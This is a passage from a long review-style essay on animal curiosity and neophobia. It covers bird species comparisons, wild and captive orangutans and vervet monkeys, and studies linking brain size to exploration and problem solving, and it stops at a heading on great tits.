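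Novelty seems to involve partly separate brain mechanisms. The signals in the choice task are familiar after weeks of training, so an animal that chooses them isn't looking for novelty. In other experiments, monkeys learned to make eye movements that brought up new pictures, though they got no extra reward for it. Nearly all dopamine neurons respond to unexpected rewards, but only some respond to new things or to signs that something new is coming. In one part of the striatum, dopamine release is associated with avoiding new objects.

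Most of this evidence is correlational, but Ahmadlou and colleagues ran an intervention. When they used light to activate particular neurons in mice, the mice preferred investigating new objects to eating. Ajuwon and colleagues, who describe the experiment, add that the mice also investigated other mice more. So activity in a specific circuit can make an animal investigate even when food is available, which would be surprising if investigating were only a search for food. This supports the second step of the argument from animals, that their curiosity is a drive for information itself. It doesn't prove it, because the mice, like Butler's monkeys, may have wanted stimulation rather than information.

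An animal could also have an epistemic drive without a dedicated circuit, since learning could be rewarding through the same neurons that respond to water. The variety of information an animal seeks is better evidence of whether it has such a drive. Nearly all the choice experiments offer information about food or water due within 15 seconds, so a narrow interest in upcoming food or water would be enough to explain the results. The few exceptions include rats that sought advance notice of electric shocks and macaques that sought information about what they would have won if they had chosen differently.

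## Which birds approach new things, and why

If the selection claim is right, a species' response to new things should depend on its diet and the dangers it faces. Birds are a good test of this because their diets, habitats and movements vary so much. Most of the evidence is about neophobia, though, because hesitation is easier to measure than interest.

### Three ecological hypotheses

The ornithologist Russell Greenberg developed the neophobia threshold hypothesis in the 1980s and set out its steps in *Relationships between juvenile object exploration and ecological specialisation in songbirds* (1999). Young birds approach and handle all sorts of objects. Once they are independent, new things tend to alarm them. A hungry bird that finds food beside a strange object must then either get used to the object or give up the food. The stronger the alarm, the fewer new foods and places the bird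 tries, and the narrower its range of foods and habitats stays. Specialists, which use few kinds of food or habitat, should therefore be more neophobic than generalists.

According to the dangerous niche hypothesis, neophobia protects animals, so it should be strongest where new things are most likely to harm them. This could make a generalist warier than a specialist, if a varied diet exposes it to more poisons and traps. Both hypotheses may be true, but together they can explain either a bold generalist or a wary one, so a fair test has to specify in advance which species face more danger.

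A third idea, island tameness, is that animals on islands with few predators have lost much of their fear. Exploring would also be less dangerous for them. The review *How to behave when marooned* found only seven studies of exploration on islands, with mixed results. Island parrots and scrub jays tended to explore more than their mainland relatives, but deer mice on Canadian river islands tended to explore less. The most direct evidence is that inquisitive brown anoles, a kind of lizard, survived less well on islets with predators than on islets without them, as one would expect if predators make exploring more dangerous.

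Greenberg's experiments at first supported the neophobia threshold hypothesis. Bay-breasted warblers, which eat many things in winter, fed beside strange objects much sooner than chestnut-sided warblers, which mostly take insects from leaves. Song sparrows, which live in many habitats, fed sooner than swamp sparrows, which live in marshes. But all these birds had grown up in the wild. When Greenberg raised both kinds of sparrow by hand in identical conditions, the song sparrows were more neophobic. The wild sparrows' wariness may therefore have resulted from their way of life rather than caused it. Greenberg allows that laboratory rearing may have distorted this result, but calls it damaging to the simplest form of the hypothesis.

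### How ravens can be both wary and inquisitive

Under the neophobia threshold hypothesis, ravens should be bold because they are extreme generalists. Young ravens fit this prediction. In experiments by the biologist Bernd Heinrich, they approached and handled every new object, and only gradually came to prefer some over others. By the time they were nearly adult, however, they had become highly neophobic towards new foods and objects. Adult ravens still explore, and Winkler and Leisler (1999) report in *Exploration and curiosity in birds* that they do so more when food is scarce. In a group, the most dominant raven approaches a new object first and the others quickly follow.

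This combination makes sense if neophobia and neophilia have different causes. Greenberg and the biologist Claudia Mettke-Hofmann proposed such a model, in which a varied diet and a complex habitat favour exploration, while dangerous foraging favours neophobia. A raven has reason for both, because a carcass can provide a lot of food, but whatever killed the animal may still be nearby.

Woodpecker finches in the Galápagos show the same combination within one species. *Coping with Uncertainty* compared birds from a dry zone, where conditions are unpredictable, with birds from a more stable forest. The dry-zone birds were more neophobic, hesitating longer to feed near an unfamiliar loudspeaker. But when the researchers put a toy car in each bird's aviary for 30 minutes, six of the eight dry-zone birds touched it, compared with two of the ten forest birds. The median dry-zone bird took 84 seconds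 to touch it. The samples were small, and although the difference in how long the birds took was significant, the difference in how many touched the car narrowly missed significance.

Upbringing can also change one tendency without changing the other. Winkler and Leisler describe moustached warblers raised in aviaries with either simple perches alone or perches plus wood-wool, paper rolls and strings. The birds from the bare aviaries took longer to feed near a new object, but they approached new objects as often as the others and interacted with them for as long.

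Young birds are not always bolder than adults. *Development of cognition in corvids*, a review of research on the crow family, reports that fear of new things increases with age in ravens and carrion crows but declines in the ʻalalā, or Hawaiian crow.

### One test for 136 species

*A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison so far. In this ManyBirds Project study, 129 researchers in 24 countries followed a common procedure to test 1,439 birds from 136 species and 25 orders. They gave each bird familiar food in a familiar dish, once with nothing nearby and once with a new object about 10 to 20 centimetres away. The objects were brightly coloured, partly shiny and a third to half the size of the bird. None had eye-like parts, which might have reminded birds of a predator.

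The main measure was how much longer a bird took to touch the food with the object there than without it. Grebes and flamingos were the most neophobic, and falcons and pheasants among the least, according to the University of Exeter's *Major new study discovers diet and migratory behaviour shape neophobia*.

Miller and colleagues sorted foods into seven categories and counted how many each species eats. After they allowed for the species' ancestry and other traits, each extra category lowered the difference score by about 62 seconds (95 per cent interval 13 to 109). A species that eats five kinds of food should therefore hesitate about four minutes less than a species that eats only one. Species that don't migrate scored about 136 seconds lower than migrants (95 per cent interval 6 to 275). Body mass, territorial behaviour, number of habitats used and use of human-altered habitats had no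 clear effect.

Miller and colleagues take the diet result as support for the neophobia threshold hypothesis. They take the migration result as support for the dangerous niche hypothesis, since migrants keep arriving in places whose dangers they have had little time to learn. In a separate analysis of the raw times, migrants took about 104 seconds longer than non-migrants to touch the food even with no object present. The object widened this gap by only about 45 seconds, and the interval for that figure included zero. So migrants may just be slower to feed under test conditions, and not especially afraid of new objects. The evidence on diet is stronger, because its effect on birds' reactions to the object held up in both analyses.

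This is only a tendency, however, as two of the three species with the broadest diets were highly neophobic. It also does not show whether wariness keeps a bird's diet narrow or a bird with a narrow diet loses little by being wary. The same uncertainty arose with Greenberg's hand-raised sparrows.

Many of the birds took the test again about two weeks later, some of them twice, so Miller and colleagues could calculate repeatability, the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between individuals. It was 0.52 for the time birds took to touch food beside a new object, so individuals were fairly consistent. But it was also 0.43 for food on its own, so part of that consistency comes from how quickly each bird feeds in general. When they allowed for ecology, repeatability was 0.61 for food beside an object but only 0.27 for the difference score. Some of that drop is expected,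 because a difference between two imprecise measurements is less precise than either.

Differences between species accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in difference scores. Scores were less consistent within larger groupings, families and orders. These figures don't isolate the effect of ancestry, since related birds often eat similar food and live in similar places.

About 90 per cent of the birds were captive, many of them in zoos, and captive birds may react to new things differently from wild birds. In the first round, 35 per cent never touched the food beside the object, so nobody knows how long they would have waited.

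### Ten members of the crow family

Corvids, the crow family, are known both for inventing solutions to problems and for being afraid of new things. Miller, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Socio-ecological correlates of neophobia in corvids*, tested 241 birds of ten corvid species at ten laboratories, using much the same method. They presented familiar food alone, beside new objects and beside new food in the form of coloured jelly. Four features of a species' way of life predicted how long its members hesitated near a new object:

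| Feature | Less neophobic species | More neophobic species |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat | Use cities | Make little or no use of cities |
| Adult social life | Family groups | Territorial pairs |
| Largest flocks | More than 100 birds | Fewer than 100 birds |
| Food storing | Large stores of a particular food in certain seasons | Varied stores all year |

Ravens were more neophobic than six of the other nine species. They fit three of the four patterns, because they mostly avoid cities in Europe, live in territorial pairs as adults and store varied food. But they also form flocks of up to 2,000, which should make them less wary.

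Cities are full of harmless new objects, some of which contain food, so urban birds might get used to novelty or evolve to fear it less. Birds in large groups might share the risk of investigating. With new food, however, species that form small flocks were less wary than those that form large ones, the reverse of the pattern with new objects. ManyBirds also found that birds tested with others were slower to feed beside new objects than birds tested alone, perhaps because each waited for another to take the risk.

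Three other features had no significant effect: whether a species lives on an island, whether it hunts live animals, and whether it belongs to the genus *Corvus*, which includes ravens and crows. Only two of the species live on islands, so this was a weak test of island tameness. The hunting result is also less clear, because the paper reports a p-value of 0.55 but a test statistic of 3.68, which corresponds to about 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

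It is also hard to tell which of seven features matters with only ten species. For example, only three of the species live in family groups, and anything else those three share could explain why they were bolder. Most species lived at only one laboratory each, so differences in housing could look like differences between species. ManyBirds did not confirm the effect of cities, although it used a broader category, human-altered habitat.

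### Parrots, with and without food

In a 2002 comparison of 61 parrot species, Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues measured neophobia by how long parrots took to eat from a familiar dish with a new object beside it, and exploration by how long they took to touch a new object placed elsewhere. Winkler and Leisler, who describe earlier reports of this work, say the two times did not correlate across species. So knowing how neophobic a parrot species is does little to predict how eager it is to explore.

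The two measures were also related to different aspects of ecology. Parrots that eat insects were more neophobic than those that eat plants, possibly because many insects are poisonous. Species from islands and forest edges were the quickest to touch an object away from food, and species that eat nuts explored objects for longest. Persistence is useful to nut-eaters because they have to open a nut before they can eat it. These results are only suggestive, because half of the parrot species had fewer than three birds each and many birds had companions present, as Miller and colleagues point out in the corvid study.

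A later experiment with ten parrot species fits the idea that information is worth more to an animal that will use it many times. For *Residency and a broad feeding spectrum are related to extensive spatial exploration*, Mettke-Hofmann, Wink and colleagues (2012) kept pairs of parrots in an aviary for at least ten days, then removed two panels to open up an unfamiliar aviary on each side. Neither contained food. They watched whichever bird entered first for up to six hours. Nomadic species, which move on when conditions worsen, spent less time exploring than species that stay in one area, and took longer to start investigating things with their beaks. *Exploration of environmental changes relates to lifestyle* (Mettke-Hofmann, Wink and colleagues, 2005) reports an earlier experiment in which resident species also explored more when new objects were put into familiar aviaries.

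In the 2012 experiment, most of the pairs were courting and the new aviaries had nest boxes, so the birds may have been looking for somewhere to breed. The nomadic species also tended to have narrower diets, so the effects of diet and movement are hard to separate in a sample of ten.

Kea, from the mountains of New Zealand, are probably the most famous explorers among parrots. Judy Diamond and Alan Bond studied them in the wild and found that they spend much of their time playing with objects, even as adults. Winkler and Leisler add that young kea may handle a simple object for hours, and their interest does not fade over the following days. Perceptual curiosity should have faded by then, so this looks more like play, or like practice for extracting food. Hungry kea handled wooden cubes more persistently than well-fed ones, so the search for food probably contributes. The kea that peeked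 into the food box whether or not it worked may have had the same habit.

### Ecology, intelligence and the birds that ignored the object

Adult ravens tend to avoid new things, while kea tend to take them apart. Both are known as clever birds, so intelligence alone doesn't explain the difference. Ecology might explain it, since kea evolved on islands and probably faced fewer predators.

The evidence for that explanation is mixed, however. *The temporal dependence of exploration on neotic style in birds*, by O’Hara, Mioduszewska and colleagues, reports more results from the touchscreen experiment in which the warier parrots and crows explored as much as the others, but later. Among the nine species tested, which included ravens and kea, those from islands did not choose unfamiliar pictures more often than the rest. Juveniles chose them more often than adults did, and the only species that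 stood out, the carrion crow, was represented by juveniles. A comparison that ignores age could therefore mistake an effect of age for a difference between species.

None of these comparisons measured intelligence, so they can't show that ecology matters and intelligence doesn't. But they show that wariness varies widely among birds reputed to be clever, and that diet helps predict wariness across birds in general. We would expect both findings if the selection claim were true. A wary raven may still be curious, though, so its wariness is not evidence against the requirement claim.

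A bold bird is not necessarily curious. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Of brave tits and shy cranes* (2025) calls birds curious when they reach food especially quickly beside a new object, but a pheasant that eats straight away may be ignoring the object. The difference score is based on when a bird touches the food and doesn't measure whether it looks at the object.

Some smaller experiments come closer to measuring curiosity. Researchers raised young reed warblers and marsh warblers among either upright or horizontal perches. When the birds later had a choice, they preferred the kind they had never encountered, until they got used to the test and behaved like wild-caught birds. Worm-eating warblers spent about half their time in trials exploring objects that never contained food. They did not lose interest over repeated trials and kept visiting these objects when they were hungry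 and other objects offered food.

As adults, these warblers find most of their winter food inside dead, curled leaves. When Greenberg gave hand-raised fledglings a variety of objects, they preferred dead leaves. Birds raised apart ranked the objects in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92, so they can't have learned the preference from each other. Carolina chickadees, which feed in many different ways, had no such shared favourite. Chickadees raised together preferred similar objects, but the correlation between separate groups was only 0.42. Selection seems to have given the warbler an interest in what it will need to search as an adult, much as the best reward function for Singh and colleagues' simulated learners favoured opening boxes. The chickadee's interests depend more on its companions, which may suit a bird that could end up eating almost anything.

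## Why captive apes explore what wild apes avoid

Bird species differ in both their genes and how they live, so it is hard to tell which makes one species warier than another. Comparing captive and wild members of a single species avoids most of that problem. Captive animals often approach and explore new things more than wild ones do, a pattern researchers call the captivity effect.

The best-known case is the orangutans that Forss and colleagues filmed. The Atlantic's *Captive Orangutans Are Curious (But Wild Ones Are Not)* (2018) describes imitation nests in the Sumatran treetops that held objects including a Swiss flag, plastic fruit and an orangutan doll. Only two wild orangutans, both adolescents, ever touched the objects, while zoo orangutans wrecked the nests within minutes. Caroline Schuppli, who worked on the experiment, recalls in the Max Planck Society's *Curious kids* (2023)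 that wild orangutans made huge circles through the forest to avoid the objects. Indifferent animals would have had no reason to take a detour, so these orangutans were probably wary.

### Do curious orangutans solve more problems?

Captive orangutans also differ from one another in curiosity. In *Curiosity boosts orang-utan problem-solving ability*, Damerius, Graber and colleagues (2017) gave 61 of them five tests of how they responded to and explored new things. Orangutans were more curious if people had cared for them in the past, and if they lived with other orangutans. The researchers then tested the animals on tool use, causal reasoning, self-control and reversal learning, in which the reward switches from one choice to another. Curiosity was the only thing that predicted their scores.

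A larger experiment suggests how curiosity might help. Damerius, Forss and colleagues (2017), in *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans*, gave 103 captive orangutans a box with honey in two channels. The easiest of four steps was to pull out a stick already tipped with honey, and the hardest was to feed a piece of rope around a bend to reach more. In ten minutes, the typical orangutan completed one step, while eleven completed none and ten completed the rope step.

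Orangutans that tried a greater variety of actions scored higher. Variety explained 27 per cent of the variation in scores, while time spent exploring explained only 9 per cent. Variety mattered more at the channels, where it explained 36 per cent of the variation, than on the rest of the box, where it explained 3 per cent.

Damerius and colleagues suggest that an interest in people makes an orangutan more willing to explore, and that exploring gives it experience that helps it solve problems. To measure interest in people, they had an unfamiliar man dressed in black stand outside each enclosure for a minute and scored how the orangutan reacted. Orangutans with higher scores explored the box in more ways and solved more of it, even though nobody was present during the test.

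The evidence for the first part of this explanation is mixed. Orangutans that were more interested in people were not noticeably quicker to touch new food or a new toy. Their rearing history also didn't predict how they explored the box or how well they did, although human care had made a difference among the 61 orangutans in the other experiment.

The link between exploring and success is stronger, but its cause is uncertain because the researchers measured both in the same ten minutes. An orangutan that already understood that the channels mattered would have concentrated on them, so understanding may have guided the exploring instead of resulting from it. An orangutan that badly wanted honey would probably have explored and succeeded more. The experiment with 61 orangutans is better in this respect because it measured curiosity in separate tests. Still, an orangutan that fears strange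 equipment will score badly on most problems, however well it reasons.

Forss and colleagues cite an experiment in which wild-caught and laboratory-raised Goffin's cockatoos, a kind of parrot, differed mainly in their willingness to take part, not in how often they came up with solutions. Captivity doesn't always improve performance, since wild Mexican jays solved problems faster than captive ones.

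To find out whether curiosity improves problem solving, researchers would have to make some randomly chosen young orangutans more curious and later compare them with the others. Curiosity probably helps captive orangutans do well on tests, but without such an experiment, it is much less certain that it makes them better at reasoning.

### A log full of honey

Plastic fruit is unlike anything in a Sumatran forest, so Schuppli and colleagues designed a less alarming object for *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans’ curiosity*. They filled a hole in a log with forest honey, fixed honeycomb to the outside and hung the log in the trees near wild orangutans at Suaq, a research site in Sumatra. They ran 170 trials with 23 orangutans that were used to having researchers nearby.

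This time they seemed interested. They looked at the log in 68 per cent of trials and approached it in 64 per cent, and all but two approached at least once. They stayed nearby for about half an hour on average. But they touched the log in only 14 trials, or 8 per cent. In six of those they used a stick, a branch or a vine, although they could have scooped out the honey with a finger.

Hungry orangutans may have approached for the honey, so looking is somewhat better evidence of curiosity than approaching. Young orangutans looked for an average of 233 seconds, mothers for 103 seconds, and adult males without cheek pads for 34 seconds. The young also approached soonest, but they were more likely than those males to scratch themselves or make calls associated with fear. Like ravens, they seem to have been both attracted and afraid.

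It isn't clear why these orangutans came so much closer than those in the earlier experiment. The log was made of familiar materials, and the orangutans had watched people put it up. Either could have reassured them.

There is less field data on African apes. Schuppli and colleagues describe a study in which wild chimpanzees showed more interest in camera traps than bonobos and gorillas did. Young apes looked at the cameras for longer than adults did. In another experiment, chimpanzees explored the materials for an unfamiliar foraging task on about 30 per cent of their visits. That figure includes watching from close by, which the orangutans' 8 per cent does not. The orangutans came within five metres of the log in about 42 per cent of trials, so the two species may not differ much.

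Forss (2019), in *Differences in novel food response between Pongo*, points out that most great apes eat a wide variety of foods yet are quite neophobic in the wild. The neophobia threshold hypothesis predicts the opposite, which is also the general tendency among birds. Gorillas, which eat mostly leaves and other fibrous plants, may be less neophobic about food than other apes because they can digest more plant toxins.

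### How orangutans handle familiar things

Laumer and colleagues recorded what orangutans did with the objects they came across every day. They logged more than 12,000 exploratory acts by 33 wild orangutans at Suaq and 24 in German and Swiss zoos. That makes 57 animals, but the paper's abstract gives the total as 51. The researchers counted an orangutan as exploring if it handled an object for some time while looking at it, often pulling it apart, and was not feeding or building a nest.

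Zoo orangutans explored more often than wild ones, though the difference was smaller before the age of four. Wild orangutans explored most at two or three years old and almost stopped at around eight, when their mothers usually wean them. Zoo mothers wean their young earlier, but zoo orangutans went on exploring into adulthood. Observers also saw more kinds of exploratory action in the zoos (123, including 13 that involved tools) than in the forest (63, including 3 that involved tools). The greater variety of objects in zoos only partly explains this, because zoo orangutans also did more with natural objects found in both places.

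A typical bout of exploring lasted 30 seconds both in the wild and in captivity, and actions that occurred in both settings first appeared at similar ages. So an orangutan's age seems to determine when it can first perform an action, while its surroundings affect how often it explores and what else it learns to do.

Nearly all the objects were familiar, so fear of new things can't explain the difference. But some of the difference may reflect opportunity or playfulness rather than curiosity. Wild orangutans spend most of their time in trees and need their hands to hold on, whereas zoo orangutans are often on the ground with both hands free. The observers also counted play with objects as exploration, because they could not reliably tell the two apart.

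### Vervet monkeys that are used to people

Zoo animals are safer than wild ones and have more food, free time and contact with people, so simply comparing the two can't show which of these differences matters. Forss and colleagues separated some of them in an experiment with vervet monkeys in South Africa. They tested two groups in a sanctuary, four wild groups that were used to researchers, and one wild group that ran away from people. They put out eight kinds of new item, including popcorn, sardines, toy cars, rubber butterflies and seashells, along with a little familiar food to attract the monkeys.

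The sanctuary monkeys approached the items most often, followed by the habituated wild monkeys and then the wild monkeys that avoided people. Both kinds of wild group live among the same predators and food supplies, so Forss and colleagues conclude that being used to people was the main reason for the difference, rather than safety or spare time.

A second test gives this some support. An unfamiliar man approached the habituated and captive groups with food to see how many monkeys would come within a metre of him. In groups where more monkeys came that close, the monkeys also touched, smelled and tasted the new items more, though they didn't approach them more often. They also explored the seashells more, which suggests that their interest wasn't just due to being used to plastic.

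But the conclusion depends heavily on a single group of 11 monkeys that avoided people, and the difference between them and the habituated wild monkeys was barely significant (p = 0.048). Researchers stood near the habituated groups during testing and had given them food before, while only cameras recorded the group that avoided people. Monkeys that run from people may also see anything that smells of people as dangerous. If so, getting used to people made the items seem safer, and safety would still be part of the explanation.

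### Danger, spare time, boredom and company

Danger is the most obvious reason for a wild animal to leave strange things alone. In the patch example, a predator could make exploring not worth the risk. *The reluctant innovator* (2016) emphasizes the absence of predators in zoos and suggests that our ancestors could have become more curious once few predators threatened them. No experiment with apes has varied danger by itself, but Forss and colleagues compared how vervet monkeys behaved in tall grass, where pythons hide, on open ground, where eagles hunt, and under trees, which are safer. The habituated wild monkeys approached new things about as often in all three places. The group that avoided people approached least, even though it was tested under trees where it often slept. So immediate danger doesn't seem to have mattered much. The monkeys could still have inherited a general wariness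 or learned it from earlier dangers.

Spare time and energy are a good explanation for how orangutans treat familiar objects. Wild orangutans almost stop exploring just when they have to start finding all their own food, and zoo orangutans never have to. But lack of time doesn't explain why wild orangutans avoid strange objects. Those in the first experiment had months to investigate, and those near the honey log spent much of each trial resting.

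Food supply also had mixed effects in the honey-log experiment. When more trees were in fruit, orangutans looked at the log for longer but took longer to approach it. Perhaps well-fed orangutans had more time to look, while hungrier ones were keener to get the honey. Suaq has so much fruit that even its poorer months are about as good as the best months in most orangutan forests, so the experiment couldn't test the effects of real hunger.

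None of these researchers tested boredom directly. Among the 61 orangutans, those that lived in company were more curious than those that lived alone. One might expect the opposite if boredom were the main cause of curiosity in captivity, since orangutans that live alone have less to do. Boredom also can't explain why the habituated wild vervet monkeys approached new things more than the wild group that avoided people.

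Another possibility, which Forss and colleagues proposed after their experiment with orangutans, is that orangutans look to others to find out what is safe. They call this the social information hypothesis. In a zoo, keepers handle unfamiliar things all the time and nothing bad happens, so they become role models in addition to the orangutan's mother. Wild orangutans explored the strange objects only after they had seen a familiar person handle them. That fits the hypothesis well, but it happened rarely. In another experiment, captive chimpanzees responded to novelty in the same way whether or not a person had demonstrated what to do.

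Other orangutans may have a similar influence. Orangutans looked at the honey log for longer and went closer to it when a companion also approached. A companion approached in 11 of the 14 trials in which an orangutan touched the log. About eight would be expected by chance, because companions approached in over half of all trials, so the difference could easily be luck. Two orangutans might also approach at the same time because both noticed the honey. African apes looked at camera traps for less time when they had more companions, though that study did not record what the companions were doing.

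Spare time seems to help explain why zoo orangutans handle ordinary objects so much, but reassurance from people seems to better explain why they are so quick to touch strange ones.

### Watching others instead of exploring

Perhaps wild orangutans explore little because they can learn what they need from others. A young orangutan spends years with its mother and can see what she eats. According to *The reluctant innovator*, wild orangutans acquire nearly all their learned skills through exploration prompted by other orangutans. Once one animal invents something useful, others learn it and the population keeps it, so few individuals have to invent anything.

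Wild orangutans at Suaq use sticks to get the seeds out of a spiny fruit, but those elsewhere seldom use tools. According to an article in Scientific American, the Suaq orangutans are probably no cleverer, since most captive orangutans can learn to use tools.

But watching others seems to encourage exploration more than replace it. Schuppli, van Noordwijk and colleagues (2020), in *Early sociability fosters later exploratory tendency in wild immature orangutans*, found that young orangutans with more company early in life later explored more. Kukofka, Young and Kunz (2025), in *The development of social attention in orangutans*, found that young zoo orangutans watched others closely more often than young wild ones did. Zoo orangutans also explore more, so if watching replaced exploring, we would expect them to watch less. However, they may have watched more because they had more orangutans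 to watch.

A young orangutan that has seen its mother open a fruit still has to handle the fruit to learn how. But watching her gives it a good idea of which fruit to handle, so it doesn't need to investigate everything it finds. Social learning is therefore an easy way to choose what to explore, which gives wild orangutans a reason to be less interested in things that no other orangutan has touched.

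### What the captivity effect means for the argument from animals

Orangutans in rehabilitation stations were born in the wild, yet Damerius and colleagues found no difference between them and zoo orangutans in how they explored the honey box. This suggests that captive orangutans are not more curious because zoos have bred them that way over generations, and that similar genes can produce an adult that takes objects apart or one that detours around a plastic flower.

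The primatologist Carel van Schaik, who worked on several of these studies, describes curiosity in wild orangutans as a "dormant potential". This description fits adults better than the young. Schuppli, Van Cauwenberghe and colleagues (2021), in *The ontogeny of exploratory object manipulation behaviour in wild orangutans*, recorded 3,200 exploratory acts by 13 young wild orangutans. Wild orangutans therefore explore a lot, but mostly when young and mostly with natural objects. Captivity seems to prolong this behaviour and extend it to less familiar objects.

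Wild adults are probably not an exception to the claim that general learners need curiosity. They have many skills and seldom explore, but they probably acquired most of those skills when they were young and exploring often. They may also still be curious, since some adults looked at the honey log for minutes at a time. They show that an animal can get by with little exploration once it has learned most of what it needs, but not that it could have learned those things without ever being curious.

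We don't know whether wild adults learn as well as zoo adults, because nobody has given both the same standard set of cognitive tests. Exploring does seem to affect what orangutans can do. In experiments reported in *An evaluation of the geographic method for recognizing innovations in nature*, zoo orangutans produced up to 13 innovations beyond the wild ones that the researchers were trying to confirm. This could support the claim that general learning requires curiosity, but zoo orangutans also have more free time and more things to experiment with, which could lead to new inventions even if they were no more curious than wild ones.

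The captivity effect is stronger evidence against the idea that intelligence makes an animal curious about everything new. Zoo orangutans fit that idea, but wild orangutans of the same species behave very differently. The selection claim can explain the contrast if orangutans' drive to explore varies with their circumstances. The food results fit that explanation less neatly than the zoo results do, because wild orangutans looked longer but approached more slowly when fruit was plentiful.

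## Do bigger brains or better problem solving go with more curiosity?

The argument from animals starts from the claim that the most intelligent animals are curious. To test this, researchers compare animals that differ in intelligence, which they usually judge by brain size or by how well an animal solves problems, such as getting food out of a closed box. People who connect intelligence with curiosity often treat three separate links as one: between brain size and problem solving, between brain size and exploration, and between exploration and problem solving.

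The links between brain size, problem solving and exploration each need separate evidence, because two correlations do not guarantee a third. Even if bigger-brained species solve more problems and better problem solvers explore more, bigger-brained species could still explore less on average. If brain size correlates with problem solving at *a*, and problem solving correlates with exploration at *b*, the correlation between brain size and exploration can lie anywhere within √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) of *ab*. When *a* and *b* are both 0.5, it can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

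### Brain size and problem solving

Elephants have bigger brains than crows mainly because they are bigger animals. Researchers therefore distinguish absolute brain size, the brain's weight or volume, from relative brain size, which is how much larger or smaller the brain is than expected for the animal's body weight. They estimate the expected size by fitting a line to the brain and body weights of many species. If the line predicts a 4-gram forebrain for a 400-gram bird, and a species of that weight has a 6-gram one, its forebrain is 50 per cent larger than expected.

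The biologist Louis Lefebvre and colleagues measured inventiveness by counting published reports of birds getting food in new ways. According to *Behavioral flexibility*, a review, groups with relatively large forebrains had more such reports, first across 17 orders of birds in North America and the British Isles and then among Australasian birds. Simon Reader and Kevin Laland found a similar correlation in primates. Larger-brained birds have also been better at establishing themselves in new regions. This fits the cognitive buffer hypothesis, developed by the ecologist Daniel Sol, that large brains help animals survive when conditions change. But hunger rather than curiosity may lead a bird in a new region to invent a way to feed.

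Species that people watch more will have more reported innovations. If one species has 20 reported innovations and 1,000 research papers, and another has 5 innovations and 100 papers, the first has more innovations but the second has more per paper. Researchers correct for this by checking whether a species has more reported innovations than expected from its number of papers. The correction can't remove every bias, since an observer who expects crows to be clever may be more likely to report a crow's trick than a pigeon's.

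*Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* compares the counts with how captive passerines, the order that includes songbirds, performed on problem-solving tests. Species with more reports of new feeding techniques did better on the tests, as did species with larger brains, in either absolute or relative size. Reports of birds eating new kinds of food did not significantly predict test performance. Eating unfamiliar food seems a more direct sign of interest in new things than inventing a technique, though it may just show that a bird eats almost anything.

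An experiment can avoid the reporting problem by giving every species the same task. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* summarises one in which Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave steel mesh boxes to 140 zoo carnivores from 39 species. Each box held one of the animal's favourite foods behind a door with a sliding bolt. Forty-nine animals opened the door, and they became faster with practice, so they were probably learning how it worked. Species with larger brains for their body size succeeded more often. Absolute brain size alone did not significantly predict success.

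Brain size and success at opening the box are loosely correlated. Nine of the 13 bears opened it and none of the five mongooses did, as brain size would suggest. But only 6 of the 25 members of the dog family opened it, though their relative brain size was about the same as the bears'. The study tested between one and nine animals per species, so one determined animal could change a species' score a lot.

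Such comparisons also have to account for shared ancestry. Bears resemble one another partly because they inherited similar brains and paws, so five species of bear are not five independent pieces of evidence. Researchers use the family tree to estimate how alike species should be through descent alone, then test whether brain size predicts success beyond that. In carnivores, the link between brain size and success remained after this correction.

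It is less clear which measure of the brain matters. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* points out that among primates, absolute brain size tracks performance much better than a standard measure of relative size. It suggests that the number of neurons in the cortex matters most. Some crows and their relatives perform as well as primates with much larger brains, and have similar numbers of neurons in the corresponding part of the brain. The ranking of species by intelligence therefore depends on the measure used.

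None of these is a measure of curiosity. In the carnivore experiment, animals that approached the box sooner were no more likely to open it, and neither were animals from species with a wider range of actions. The box contained food, so even the animals that approached quickly could have done so because they were hungry.

### Guppies bred for bigger brains

Researchers can test whether a bigger brain makes an animal explore more by breeding for brain size and seeing whether behaviour changes too. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* describes such a breeding experiment. The researchers started three separate populations of 75 pairs. Once each pair had bred, they killed the parents and weighed their brains. They then bred separately from the offspring of the quarter of pairs with the largest brains for their body size and the offspring of the quarter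 with the smallest. After two generations, relative brain size differed between the large-brained and small-brained lines by roughly 8 per cent in males and 9 per cent in females.

In *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) put 72 of these fish one at a time into a round white arena for 15 minutes. A frightened guppy swims fast along the wall. As it calms down, it slows and takes a more winding path. Kotrschal and colleagues measured exploration by how quickly a fish's path became more winding, and boldness by how long it spent in the open centre.

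All the fish swam more winding paths over time, but the change was greater in those with large brains. In the fitted model, when time increased tenfold, winding increased 1.9-fold for small-brained fish and 2.3-fold for large-brained fish. Large-brained females were bolder than small-brained females, but males showed no such difference. In another test, large-brained fish of both sexes produced less of the stress hormone cortisol when confined in a beaker.

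This is some of the best evidence that brain size affects exploration, but the analysis drew on about 3,000 twenty-second intervals from only 72 fish. It apparently accounted for differences between individual fish in their averages but not in their rates of change, which would make the difference look more certain than it is. A simpler possible explanation than curiosity is that large-brained fish took winding paths because they were less afraid, since they calmed down faster and produced less cortisol.

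Their response to new food fits that interpretation better than a general attraction to novelty. Kotrschal and colleagues offered 48 fish sinking pellets in place of the flakes and shrimp they were used to, and the large-brained fish were less willing to eat them. In the fitted model, a typical small-brained female would eat on about 90 per cent of occasions and a large-brained one on about 78 per cent. For males the figures are 42 and 22 per cent. Kotrschal and colleagues think this is because large-brained fish stick more firmly to a routine.

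Selection on brain size might also have favoured genes that affect stress directly, in which case the larger brain would not be the cause of the calmer behaviour. Using three separate populations makes it less likely that such genes became more common by chance, but no less likely that the same genes affect both brain size and stress. Which part of the brain is larger also seems to matter. Other researchers bred guppies for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, and *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* cites earlier results in which this had no effect on boldness.

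Bigger brains did not help with every kind of learning either. Large-brained females did better at a number task, and large-brained males were better at finding their way. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a test of 96 females from later generations, in which researchers repeatedly switched which choice was rewarded. Brain size did not predict how these fish went about learning.

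### Great tits bred to explore

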